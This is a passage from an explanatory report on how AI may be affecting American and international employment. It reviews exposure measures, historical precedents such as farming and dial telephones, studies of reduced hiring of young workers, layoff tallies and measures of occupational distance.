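The usage measure is better evidence than the theoretical one of what employers and workers are doing now, but it is a lower limit because it leaves out lawyers who use specialist legal software and programmers who prefer another company's model. It also depends partly on the theoretical measure, because a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0 doesn't count even if people do it with Claude every day.

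Massenkoff and McCrory found one sign that measures of AI's actual use are more informative than theoretical scores. For every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 0.6 points less job growth by 2034, while the theoretical scores alone showed no such relationship. The link is slight, and the Bureau's projections may be wrong. They also recall an earlier warning that about a quarter of American jobs were easy to move abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs had grown healthily.

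International estimates also differ. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in January 2026 that AI was likely to affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% worldwide, as reported by Fortune (2026). The International Labour Organization's 2025 index, *Generative AI and jobs*, gives lower figures, with a quarter of workers worldwide in occupations with some exposure, ranging from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones. Only 3.3% of the world's workers are in its most exposed category, which is mostly clerical work and includes a larger share of women than of men. Both organisations find lower exposure in poorer countries, which have less office work exposed to AI.

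### Broader than the decline of farming?

The table compares AI's reach with the share of American workers in some occupations and industries that machines later shrank. The shares for single occupations come from the census counts used earlier. The manufacturing figure is a share of nonfarm employees, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them.

| Group | Share of American workers |
|---|---|
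| Farming, 1900 | 41% |
| Manufacturing, early 1950s | About a third |
| Bookkeepers and cashiers, 1930 | 1.5% |
| Teamsters, 1910 | 1.2% |
| Telephone operators, 1930 | 0.5% |
| Occupations more than half exposed to AI, 2026 (the version adjusted to Claude use) | 23% (7% to 34%, depending on the credit for extra software) |

AI reaches many times more workers than the truck or the dial telephone displaced. But it reaches a smaller share of the workforce than farming employed in 1900, unless one counts every task that future software might speed up. This comparison overstates AI's effect on jobs, because the farm figure counts jobs that mostly disappeared, while the AI figure counts jobs with tasks that AI could speed up. Many of those jobs will survive, as accounting jobs did.

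AI has a broader reach than earlier technologies mainly because it can affect many kinds of jobs at once. Farming's share of employment fell to 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, according to figures Quartz takes from the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The decline averaged about half a percentage point a year for seventy years, so other industries had to absorb roughly one worker in every 200 each year. Manufacturing has since fallen to about 8% of employees, an average of a third of a point a year. Farm machines also arrived one at a time and did not affect the office jobs that farmers' children might take. A law firm, an insurer and a call centre can all start using the same AI program in the same week, and offices are among the places where people from shrinking industries used to find work.

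The computer is a closer precedent for AI. By 1993 almost half of American workers used a keyboard at work, and computers had taken over routine parts of many different jobs at once. This led to a long decline in clerical and other middle-paid work, but not to mass unemployment. So a technology can reach a large share of occupations at once without causing mass unemployment, although AI may leave people far fewer office tasks than computers did.

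The breadth of AI's reach may help displaced workers in one respect. According to a 2026 Brookings review, office and administrative jobs are spread fairly evenly across the country. Factory job losses from Chinese competition were concentrated in particular towns, whereas a displaced clerk may still find employers nearby. However, the clerk may lack the skills those employers want.

### A limit on how fast an economy changes

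The Economist cites farming as one example of how slowly new technology displaces workers. Recognisably modern tractors appeared at the start of the twentieth century, but the farm workforce took generations to decline. In England, agriculture's share of the workforce has been falling since the sixteenth century without ever collapsing.

The magazine supports this with a 2012 paper by the economist Robert Gordon, who found that since 1300, output per person in the most advanced economy of the time has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year. Some countries have grown faster, but only by catching up with a richer one. The magazine reasons that if the leading economy has never grown faster than that, new technology has never destroyed jobs very fast.

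As a rough calculation, if firms halved the staff in occupations that employ 23% of workers over five years and still produced as much as before, they would free 11.5% of the workforce. If all of these people found equally productive jobs, output would rise by about 13%, or 2.5% a year. This change alone would reach Gordon's limit, which would be extraordinary by historical standards. Spread over twenty years, it would add only about 0.6% a year.

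But the limit applies to growth in output, not to displacement. If laid-off workers don't find new work, output per person stays the same, and the economy grows at well under 2.5% while unemployment rises sharply. Self-checkout tills are a small example of machines that displace workers with hardly any gain in output. Gordon's finding also describes only what has happened so far. It is strong evidence because it covers seven centuries, but nobody has shown that an economy cannot grow faster.

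### Trying a tool and reorganising a firm

People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, the internet or any other technology with comparable data, according to research described by Chicago Booth Review. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and computer use at work did not reach a similar level until 1993.

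Comparing how quickly workers adopted AI and personal computers exaggerates the difference, because a firm in 1985 had to buy each worker a machine costing thousands of dollars, while a worker in 2025 needed only a browser on an existing computer. The comparison also counts someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email once a month the same as someone who uses it all day.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers. The Brookings review cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than one-fifth of American firms were using AI in any capacity, and fewer still were using it directly to produce goods or services. The gap between this survey and the survey of workers exists partly because workers often use chatbots without telling their employers, and because a survey of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank.

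The slower figure matters more for jobs. If a bookkeeper uses a chatbot to save two hours a week, she may go home earlier or do more careful work, and the firm employs as many bookkeepers as before. To employ fewer, the firm has to connect the program to its clients' records, decide who checks the entries, divide the clients among fewer people and perhaps change what it charges. American manufacturers went through a similar stage with electricity, whose share of the power they used rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930. They spent much of that time working out how to arrange factories that no longer needed a central steam engine.

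A language model could in theory speed up authorising drug refills and giving pharmacies the prescription details, and Eloundou and colleagues rate the task as fully exposed. But Massenkoff and McCrory found no record of anyone using Claude for it. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a person to check the result can all delay the use of a language model for tasks it can do.

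AI may shorten this stage in a way that electric motors could not. Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that sufficiently good language models could help write the software needed to put them to use. Mouchel and colleagues describe an assistant that can work in the programs an office already has, so the firm doesn't need to rebuild its systems first. Firms would still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, and nobody has shown that AI speeds that up.

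Guy Berger, a labour economist, expects the whole change to take "years and probably decades". In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he predicts a long series of staggered transitions, some of them rapid, with more change inside roles than between them. That would resemble the switch to dial telephones, which took sixty years across the country but replaced the operators at a single exchange within minutes.

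### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

Economists check for unusual disruption by measuring how much the mix of occupations changes from one period to another. They commonly add up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment, then halve the total so that a move from one occupation to another counts once. If bookkeepers fall from 10 to 7 in every 100 workers and nurses rise from 20 to 23, the changes add up to 6 and the measure is 3%.

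According to the Brookings review, the mix of jobs in the US changed about as fast in the three years before the review as it did when commercial computers were spreading after 1984 and the commercial internet after 1996. The change didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release. The mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when workers left farms for factories and then for offices. The years after 2019 also include the pandemic, which shifted many workers for reasons unrelated to AI.

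David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers noted in a 2024 review of past technological change, cited by Brookings, that jobs can shift substantially between kinds of work even when the economy as a whole is changing slowly. In the 1990s and 2000s, for instance, American job growth was strongest at the top and bottom of the skill range, but between 2016 and 2022 it was strongest only at the top.

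The newest figures are consistent with the Brookings review. The Yale Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

That is good evidence against a broad upheaval so far, but the measure can miss the collapse of individual occupations. Teamsters fell from about 1% of American workers in 1920 to a quarter of 1% in 1930, which changed the national mix of occupations by less than one percentage point. Half a dozen occupations could collapse in the same way today without making the total change look unusual. The measure also misses changes within a job, such as when a bookkeeper keeps the title but most of the work changes.

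*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs over the coming decade. The range is 6 million to 16 million, depending largely on how fast firms adopt automation. With roughly 160 million people in work, that is between 0.4% and 1% of workers a year, so the upper end would be about twice the pace of the farm decline, which was half a percentage point a year. Even that understates the difference for the people concerned, because much of the farm decline consisted of children who never became farmers, while McKinsey is counting workers who already have jobs.

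### What ordinary departures can absorb

In the bookkeeping example, firms could avoid layoffs if the program spread slowly enough for them to cut jobs through retirements alone. The same applies to any occupation. An occupation that shrinks 3.4% a year halves in 20 years, since 0.966 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.5. To halve in 5 years, it must shrink 12.9% a year.

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and 4% of them retire or move to other work each year. Actual rates vary widely, and the rate among telephone operators reached 40%.

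In the 20-year case, employers need to cut 34 jobs in the first year, and 40 people leave anyway, so nobody loses a job. In the 5-year case, employers need to cut 129 jobs in the first year, and the same 40 leave, so 89 others lose their jobs. Even if employers put off dismissals and hire no one for five years, 815 of the original workers remain, and employers must then dismiss 315 of them.

Occupations have shrunk at both speeds. The yearly falls below are averages over each period.

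| | Average fall per year |
|---|---|
| Farming's share of American workers, 1900–1945 | 2.1% |
| Farming's share of American workers, 1945–1970 | 5.4% |
| Travel agents since about 2000 | About 3.6% |
| Teamsters, 1920–1930 | 11.6% |

Farming's share of jobs fell by three-quarters in the 25 years after 1945, faster than in the 20-year case. Part of that fall came from growth in other jobs, which lowers farming's share even if no farmer leaves. The teamsters' decline was close to the 5-year case, and they probably moved into truck driving, a closely related job. The forecasts that worry people most, such as the loss of half of entry-level office jobs within a few years, match the teamsters' pace, but in occupations where it is less clear what related job workers could move into.

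Even when jobs disappear slowly, newcomers have fewer openings. If 40 people leave and employers cut 34 jobs, they hire 6 new workers in the first year instead of 40. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be affecting the American labour market in this way, with slower hiring and little rise in unemployment.

A high departure rate doesn't protect everyone. With 40% of their staff leaving each year, the telephone companies could have halved their workforce in under two years without dismissing anyone, but operators who had meant to stay were still worse off when their exchange switched to dial.

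Some of the 40 people who leave each year do so because another employer has offered them a better job. If AI shrinks several kinds of office work at once, there will be fewer such offers, so fewer of the cuts can come from people choosing to leave.

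## What employment data show so far

When employers shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave, young workers are affected first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University have looked for this pattern in records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they found no sign of widespread job loss from AI, but they did find a large and growing employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

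### The gap for young workers

The economists followed a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

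Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

The headline figure in earlier versions of the paper was 13%, then 16%. Those figures came from a different calculation, which controlled for anything that affected a whole firm at once, so the rise from 13% to 19% overstates how much has changed.

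The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers in the most exposed occupations leave their jobs has fallen at least as much as the rate in the least exposed occupations. If layoffs were the cause, young workers in the most exposed occupations would be leaving more often than others. California may be an exception, as researchers using unemployment insurance claims there found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

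Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate occupations where Claude mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automation, and this effect shrank steadily with age. More assistance was not associated with such a slowdown, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. The economists consider this age pattern their most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs.

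### Four reasons for caution

Education is the biggest complication. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main estimate, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the gap to 9 points. In a second sample, the same adjustment reduced it from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

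It is hard to tell which figure is more accurate because AI exposure and degrees are so closely correlated. Graduates make up at most 35% of the workforce in every occupation in the least exposed fifth. If AI does the kind of work that people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is closer to the truth. If graduates have struggled for another reason, such as schooling lost to the pandemic, 9 points is closer.

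Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and their lead over the least exposed occupations peaked in mid-2020. Among young workers, they have since lost about 30 points of employment relative to the least exposed. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018–19.

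Estimates that compare exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm still point to a decline for young workers, but they became more sensitive to the details of the method after the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations. ADP's records lack a job title for about 30% of the sample, and the economists fill these gaps from workers' other records where they can.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, since it has many large employers and very few with under ten staff. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, against 13 in ADP's data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the Census figures show exposed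 occupations growing faster. The Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

Other government data support the direction of the result. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), L. C. Tucker of the Census Bureau used records that match employers to employees and grouped workers by state and industry. In the fifth of groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The records do not show occupations, so a bank's tellers and programmers count as equally exposed.

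Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, checked the result in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, they found that the share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. The drop came from fewer people moving into exposed jobs directly from outside the workforce, such as from college, rather than from layoffs. Atkinson and Yamco estimate that even if all the missing workers had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people.

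### Did the decline start too early?

Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), think higher interest rates explain the Stanford team's findings. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they examined more than 238 million online job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and ChatGPT did not appear until November.

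AI also poorly explains the job losses in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the total decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's programming interface to other companies only that March, and it did not release its version for large businesses until August. Firms across the country are unlikely to have tested an unreliable chatbot, rebuilt their procedures around it and cut junior hiring within six months.

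Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how an ordinary hiring freeze can seem to target young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and for a year firms neither hire nor dismiss anyone. As everyone ages a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses its 25-year-olds and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks from 400 to 300, or by 25%. The group aged 30 to 40 loses 100 people and gains 100, so its size doesn't change.

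This is a good reason not to read much into the age pattern alone, but it doesn't explain why exposed occupations fare worse than others. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute that difference to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, against less than 2% in the least exposed, and they argue that these industries suffer most when borrowing is expensive. They add that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

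The later data give less support to the interest-rate explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening for more than three years, including a period when rates levelled off and then fell. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the 18-point estimate hardly changed. That test is weaker than it looks, because the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. They also found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where ageing should affect the figures less.

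*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* also finds a decline that began before ChatGPT's launch, according to Nemecek's summary for the organisation SSTI. The research included an analysis of over 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to enter exposed jobs and took longer to get them. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations rose before the launch and levelled off afterwards in most states.

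The Harvard economist David Deming blames remote work for the fall in junior hiring, which he dates to about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Inexperienced employees learn by sitting near experienced ones, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. The New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. In ADP's data, however, young workers in occupations exposed to AI did worse whether or not their jobs could be done from home. Researchers using social media profiles and job postings found that remote work accounted for much of the link with AI, so the estimated role of remote work seems to depend on the data.

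### Graduates looking for work in 2026

If AI is only now good enough to replace junior staff, the graduates of 2026 should be the first to suffer badly. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this using Current Population Survey data up to August 2026 on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared each summer with earlier summers.

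Unemployment among young graduates did not jump in summer 2026. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates, or with young people without degrees, who share the same economy but face different employers. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not increase significantly in 2026 either. Graduates' unemployment had some link with how many jobs in an occupation were remote, which fits Deming's view better than Brynjolfsson's.

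A comparison with the summers of 2023, 2024 and 2025 could understate AI's effect, because AI may already have been reducing hiring then. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The survey also includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a moderate rise in their unemployment.

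Fairlie and Wu's result and the Stanford one can both be true. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure employment in the exposed occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count only graduates without work. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a restaurant manager would lower the first measure without adding to the second. Neither result shows much about how good the replacement jobs are.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

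Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, in a 2025 report for the research group Economic Innovation Group, found that among workers of all ages, those most exposed to AI earned more than the least exposed and were less likely to be unemployed. They acknowledge that the exposed workers also had more education, which would give them an advantage with or without AI. The test of AI's effect is therefore whether that initial advantage is shrinking.

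In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though they saw signs of slower hiring of young workers. McCrory repeated the assessment in July with newer data, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had fared no worse than others. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory wrote, at least not because of AI. McCrory's explanation is that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the official list, and that people still have to direct it and catch its errors.

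McCrory's forecast contradicts the warnings of his chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in June that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. But the forecast covers one year, while Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment covered up to five years from May 2025.

Unemployment by occupation is also a poor measure of harm to beginners because, as Atkinson and Yamco explain, the survey records an unemployed person's last occupation. A computer science graduate who waited tables in college and has never found work as a programmer counts as an unemployed waiter. McCrory's evidence is therefore informative about people who already had exposed jobs but not very informative about people trying to get one.

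In November, Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reached a different result in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026). He found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not losing jobs faster.

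Unemployment can rise without more layoffs if people take longer to find work. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 workers lose their jobs each month. If each needs four months to find another, about 40 are out of work at any time, and if each needs five months, about 50 are. In this example, the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who start a job each month, falls from 25% to 20%.

Kaymak and McCrory may disagree partly because Kaymak measures exposure by what AI could do, while McCrory measures it by what people do with Claude. Kaymak's results also differ from those of Atkinson and Yamco, who found no clear link between exposure and the job-finding rates of the unemployed, but Atkinson and Yamco's data ended in September 2025.

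Even if AI is lengthening job searches, it may account for less than half of the increase. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), an August brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, divides workers by how steadily they usually work and by whether their occupation is exposed to AI. It then measures how much each group contributed to the fall in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026.

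The rate fell the most for steadily employed people in exposed occupations. Before 2023, their rate had closely tracked that of steady workers in less exposed jobs, apart from a brief gap in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading. But this group includes relatively few of the unemployed and accounts for at most a third of the national decline. Less exposed workers account for about half, and their difficulties must have another cause. The brief's exposure score dates from 2020, before modern chatbots, so it may have misclassified some occupations.

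### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

Most of these studies compare occupations, which can decline for many reasons. Researchers in Denmark can make a sharper comparison because they can see which workplaces have adopted AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the late 2024 responses, from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, to official monthly records of earnings and hours.

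One study compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after the technology arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was zero, with estimates precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2% after two years. The effect was also zero for daily users and for people who said the tools saved them a lot of time. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output.

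Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI has also declined in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline was no worse at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that did not. This is the best single piece of evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

This study is weaker evidence about 2026, because its records stop in December 2024 and AI programs have since become able to carry out long tasks with little help. The comparison between firms is also less clear, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers offered no tools, training or encouragement. And a firm without AI could still hire fewer juniors because it expects to need fewer soon, or because a rival with AI has taken its customers. Both kinds of firm would then cut hiring, so comparing them would show no effect.

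### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

The largest estimate of AI's possible effect comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers projected the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, so 1.5 million jobs are "missing".

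The size of the gap depends on which years the trend line is fitted to. Factors unrelated to AI would explain the whole gap if they have slowed white-collar employment growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since 2019. Low immigration and an ageing population could account for some of that slowdown, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

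Two of their other findings do not depend on the line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share barely changed across the wider economy. Iscenko and Curto Millet had found junior and senior postings falling together, but their data ended in August 2025, and the difference between them may be recent.

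Announced layoffs are a more direct count, though hardly a better one. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tallies the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 75,321 planned cuts in November, 71% more than in October. Employers blamed AI for 28% of the November cuts, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). The employers that blamed AI included makers of consumer products and insurers as well as technology companies.

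*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives more of the same firm's figures. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, up 160% on a year earlier. Such a sharp monthly rise suggests that the total probably depends on a few big companies.

Those 142,393 cuts amount to fewer than one American worker in a thousand. The count misses firms that shrink by not hiring, which other evidence suggests is happening. It can also overstate the role of AI, because shareholders may prefer news that a company is automating to news that it hired too many people in 2021. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Total announced cuts for the year were down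 41%, even as employers cited AI more often.

Workers' own accounts have a similar flaw. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite surveys in which most recent graduates believed AI was reducing entry-level jobs in their field, but an applicant who never hears back can't tell whether the firm bought an AI program, lost a client or hired someone else.

### The newest official figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (CBS News, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The government also lowered its estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

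One bad month of payroll data means little, because a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). November's figure is therefore indistinguishable from no change, and its 96,000 shortfall from the forecast is within the same margin.

Unemployment fell to 4%, partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026) that, with almost no net immigration, this is fast enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. Weak job growth is therefore weaker evidence of low demand for workers than it was when the workforce was growing quickly.

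The detailed figures for October do not suggest a collapse in office work. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6%, against 4.1% for everyone. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs since a low in October 2025. The information industry, which includes software publishing, lost about 33,000 jobs from August to October, according to the same release. National totals this broad could easily hide an employment shortfall among workers in their early twenties, who are a small part of the workforce.

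### Telling AI apart from the other explanations

Each explanation predicts a different course for the decline.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Hiring falls from spring 2022 and recovers after rates come down | Postings fell on time, but the gap for young workers kept widening after rates fell |
| End of the pandemic hiring boom | Exposed occupations return to their old position and stop there | They were back by November 2022, then lost about 18 points more |
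| Remote work | Young people lose out in jobs that can move home, whatever AI can do | The evidence conflicts, and ADP's data show a gap in other jobs too |
| AI doing junior tasks | The decline starts after usable tools arrive, grows as they improve and is worst where firms automate | It has grown and is worst where people use Claude to automate, but it started too early, and Danish firms with chatbots did no worse up to 2024 |

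No single explanation in the table fits all the evidence. Most plausibly, interest rates and the end of the boom started the decline, and AI has helped prolong it, probably more since 2025 than before. Brynjolfsson was cautious about the cause in June, telling Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, still attributes young people's difficulties to a job market in which firms do little hiring or firing.

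Comparing the same occupation at firms that automate it at different times would give better evidence. If a firm's junior hiring drops soon after it automates, while similar firms keep hiring until they automate too, neither interest rates nor the pandemic could easily explain the drop. The Stanford economists cannot run this test because ADP withholds the names of its client firms. They compared states instead and found the steepest fall in employment for exposed young workers where people use Claude most, but those states may also have more technology firms that over-hired in 2021.

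Feigenbaum and Gross could more easily measure the effect of automation on telephone operators because cities got dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, for example, got them fourteen years before Lowell. ChatGPT became available in every American town on the same day, so researchers cannot compare towns that got it earlier with towns that got it later.

### Beginners instead of incumbents

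AI has so far hurt different workers than the automation of telephone switchboards did. When exchanges switched to dial, established operators lost their jobs, while young women who came later found other work at about the same rate as before. People who already hold jobs exposed to AI have mostly kept them, and the shortfall in employment is among people who have not yet started in those jobs.

The difference probably comes from how each technology was introduced. Dial service replaced an exchange's local operators overnight, whereas AI takes over parts of a job. A firm can adjust to that by not replacing people who leave, as the low rate of departures and dismissals suggests. AI may also be better at what a beginner learned in college than at what an experienced employee learned on the job. In ADP's data, experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on knowledge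 learned on the job.

The two cases look most alike in Fairlie and Wu's result, because young people seem to be finding other work. In towns that switched to dial telephones, they went into restaurant, typing and secretarial jobs. Secretaries and administrative assistants are now among the largest occupations in the most exposed third, so a graduate who cannot get a first job in programming may find fewer secretarial openings too.

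## Whether displaced workers can move to other occupations

Many people expect workers displaced by AI to take longer to move into new occupations than workers displaced by earlier machines did. One reason is that knowledge work depends on specialised skills, which may be worth little elsewhere. Another is that AI may also change the occupations people retrain for. A teamster in 1920 could learn to drive a truck in weeks and count on trucks needing drivers for decades. A bookkeeper who takes a two-year course in financial analysis can be much less sure what analysts will be doing when she finishes.

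### The distance between two occupations

Economists often compare occupations by their tasks, because people move more easily between jobs that involve similar work. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, sort tasks into manual, routine and cognitive ones, and measure the distance between two occupations as

D = Σ x × log(x ÷ y)

x is the share of one kind of task in the first occupation, y is its share in the second, and Σ means adding up the results for all three kinds. D is zero when the two occupations have the same mix of tasks and rises as the mixes diverge. The shares in this example are invented.

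| | Manual | Routine | Cognitive | Distance from bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| Payroll clerk | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.03 |
| Physiotherapist | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.83 |

For the payroll clerk, the sum is 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6 ÷ 0.7) + 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.03. Physiotherapy is almost 30 times as far from bookkeeping, mainly because routine work fills most of a bookkeeper's day and little of a physiotherapist's.

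Moving into payroll work may not help a bookkeeper for long, since a program that can keep accounts can probably run a payroll too. Many displaced office workers could face the same problem, because the occupations easiest for them to enter are the ones closest to their own, where the same program is most likely to be useful.

The measure is crude. It puts lawyers and programmers close together because both do mostly cognitive work, although neither could do the other's job. It also ignores licences and the years of study that some occupations require.

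### Factory work after 1900 and computer work after 1980

Adão and colleagues argue that differences in the skills occupations require help explain why Americans moved quickly into factory occupations after 1900 and slowly into computer-intensive ones after 1980. They used census records of men aged 16 to 64 to test whether employment grew faster in the occupations that each technology favoured. These included machinists and toolmakers in the earlier period, and scientists, managers and instructors in the later one.

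| | Factory technology, 1900–1940 | Computers and communications, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in favoured occupations | Grew quickly from the start | Grew faster than elsewhere only after 2000 |
| Relative pay | Rose little | Rose quickly in the 1980s |
| Response of men under 30, compared with men aged 30 to 64 | 21% larger | 124% larger |
| Tasks, compared with other occupations | Similar | Very different |

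Pay in computer-intensive occupations rose long before employment did, which suggests that firms wanted more skilled workers than there were. If firms had simply been slow to adopt computers, pay and employment would both have risen slowly. Men over 30 hardly moved into these occupations, so employment could not grow much until younger men entered the workforce.

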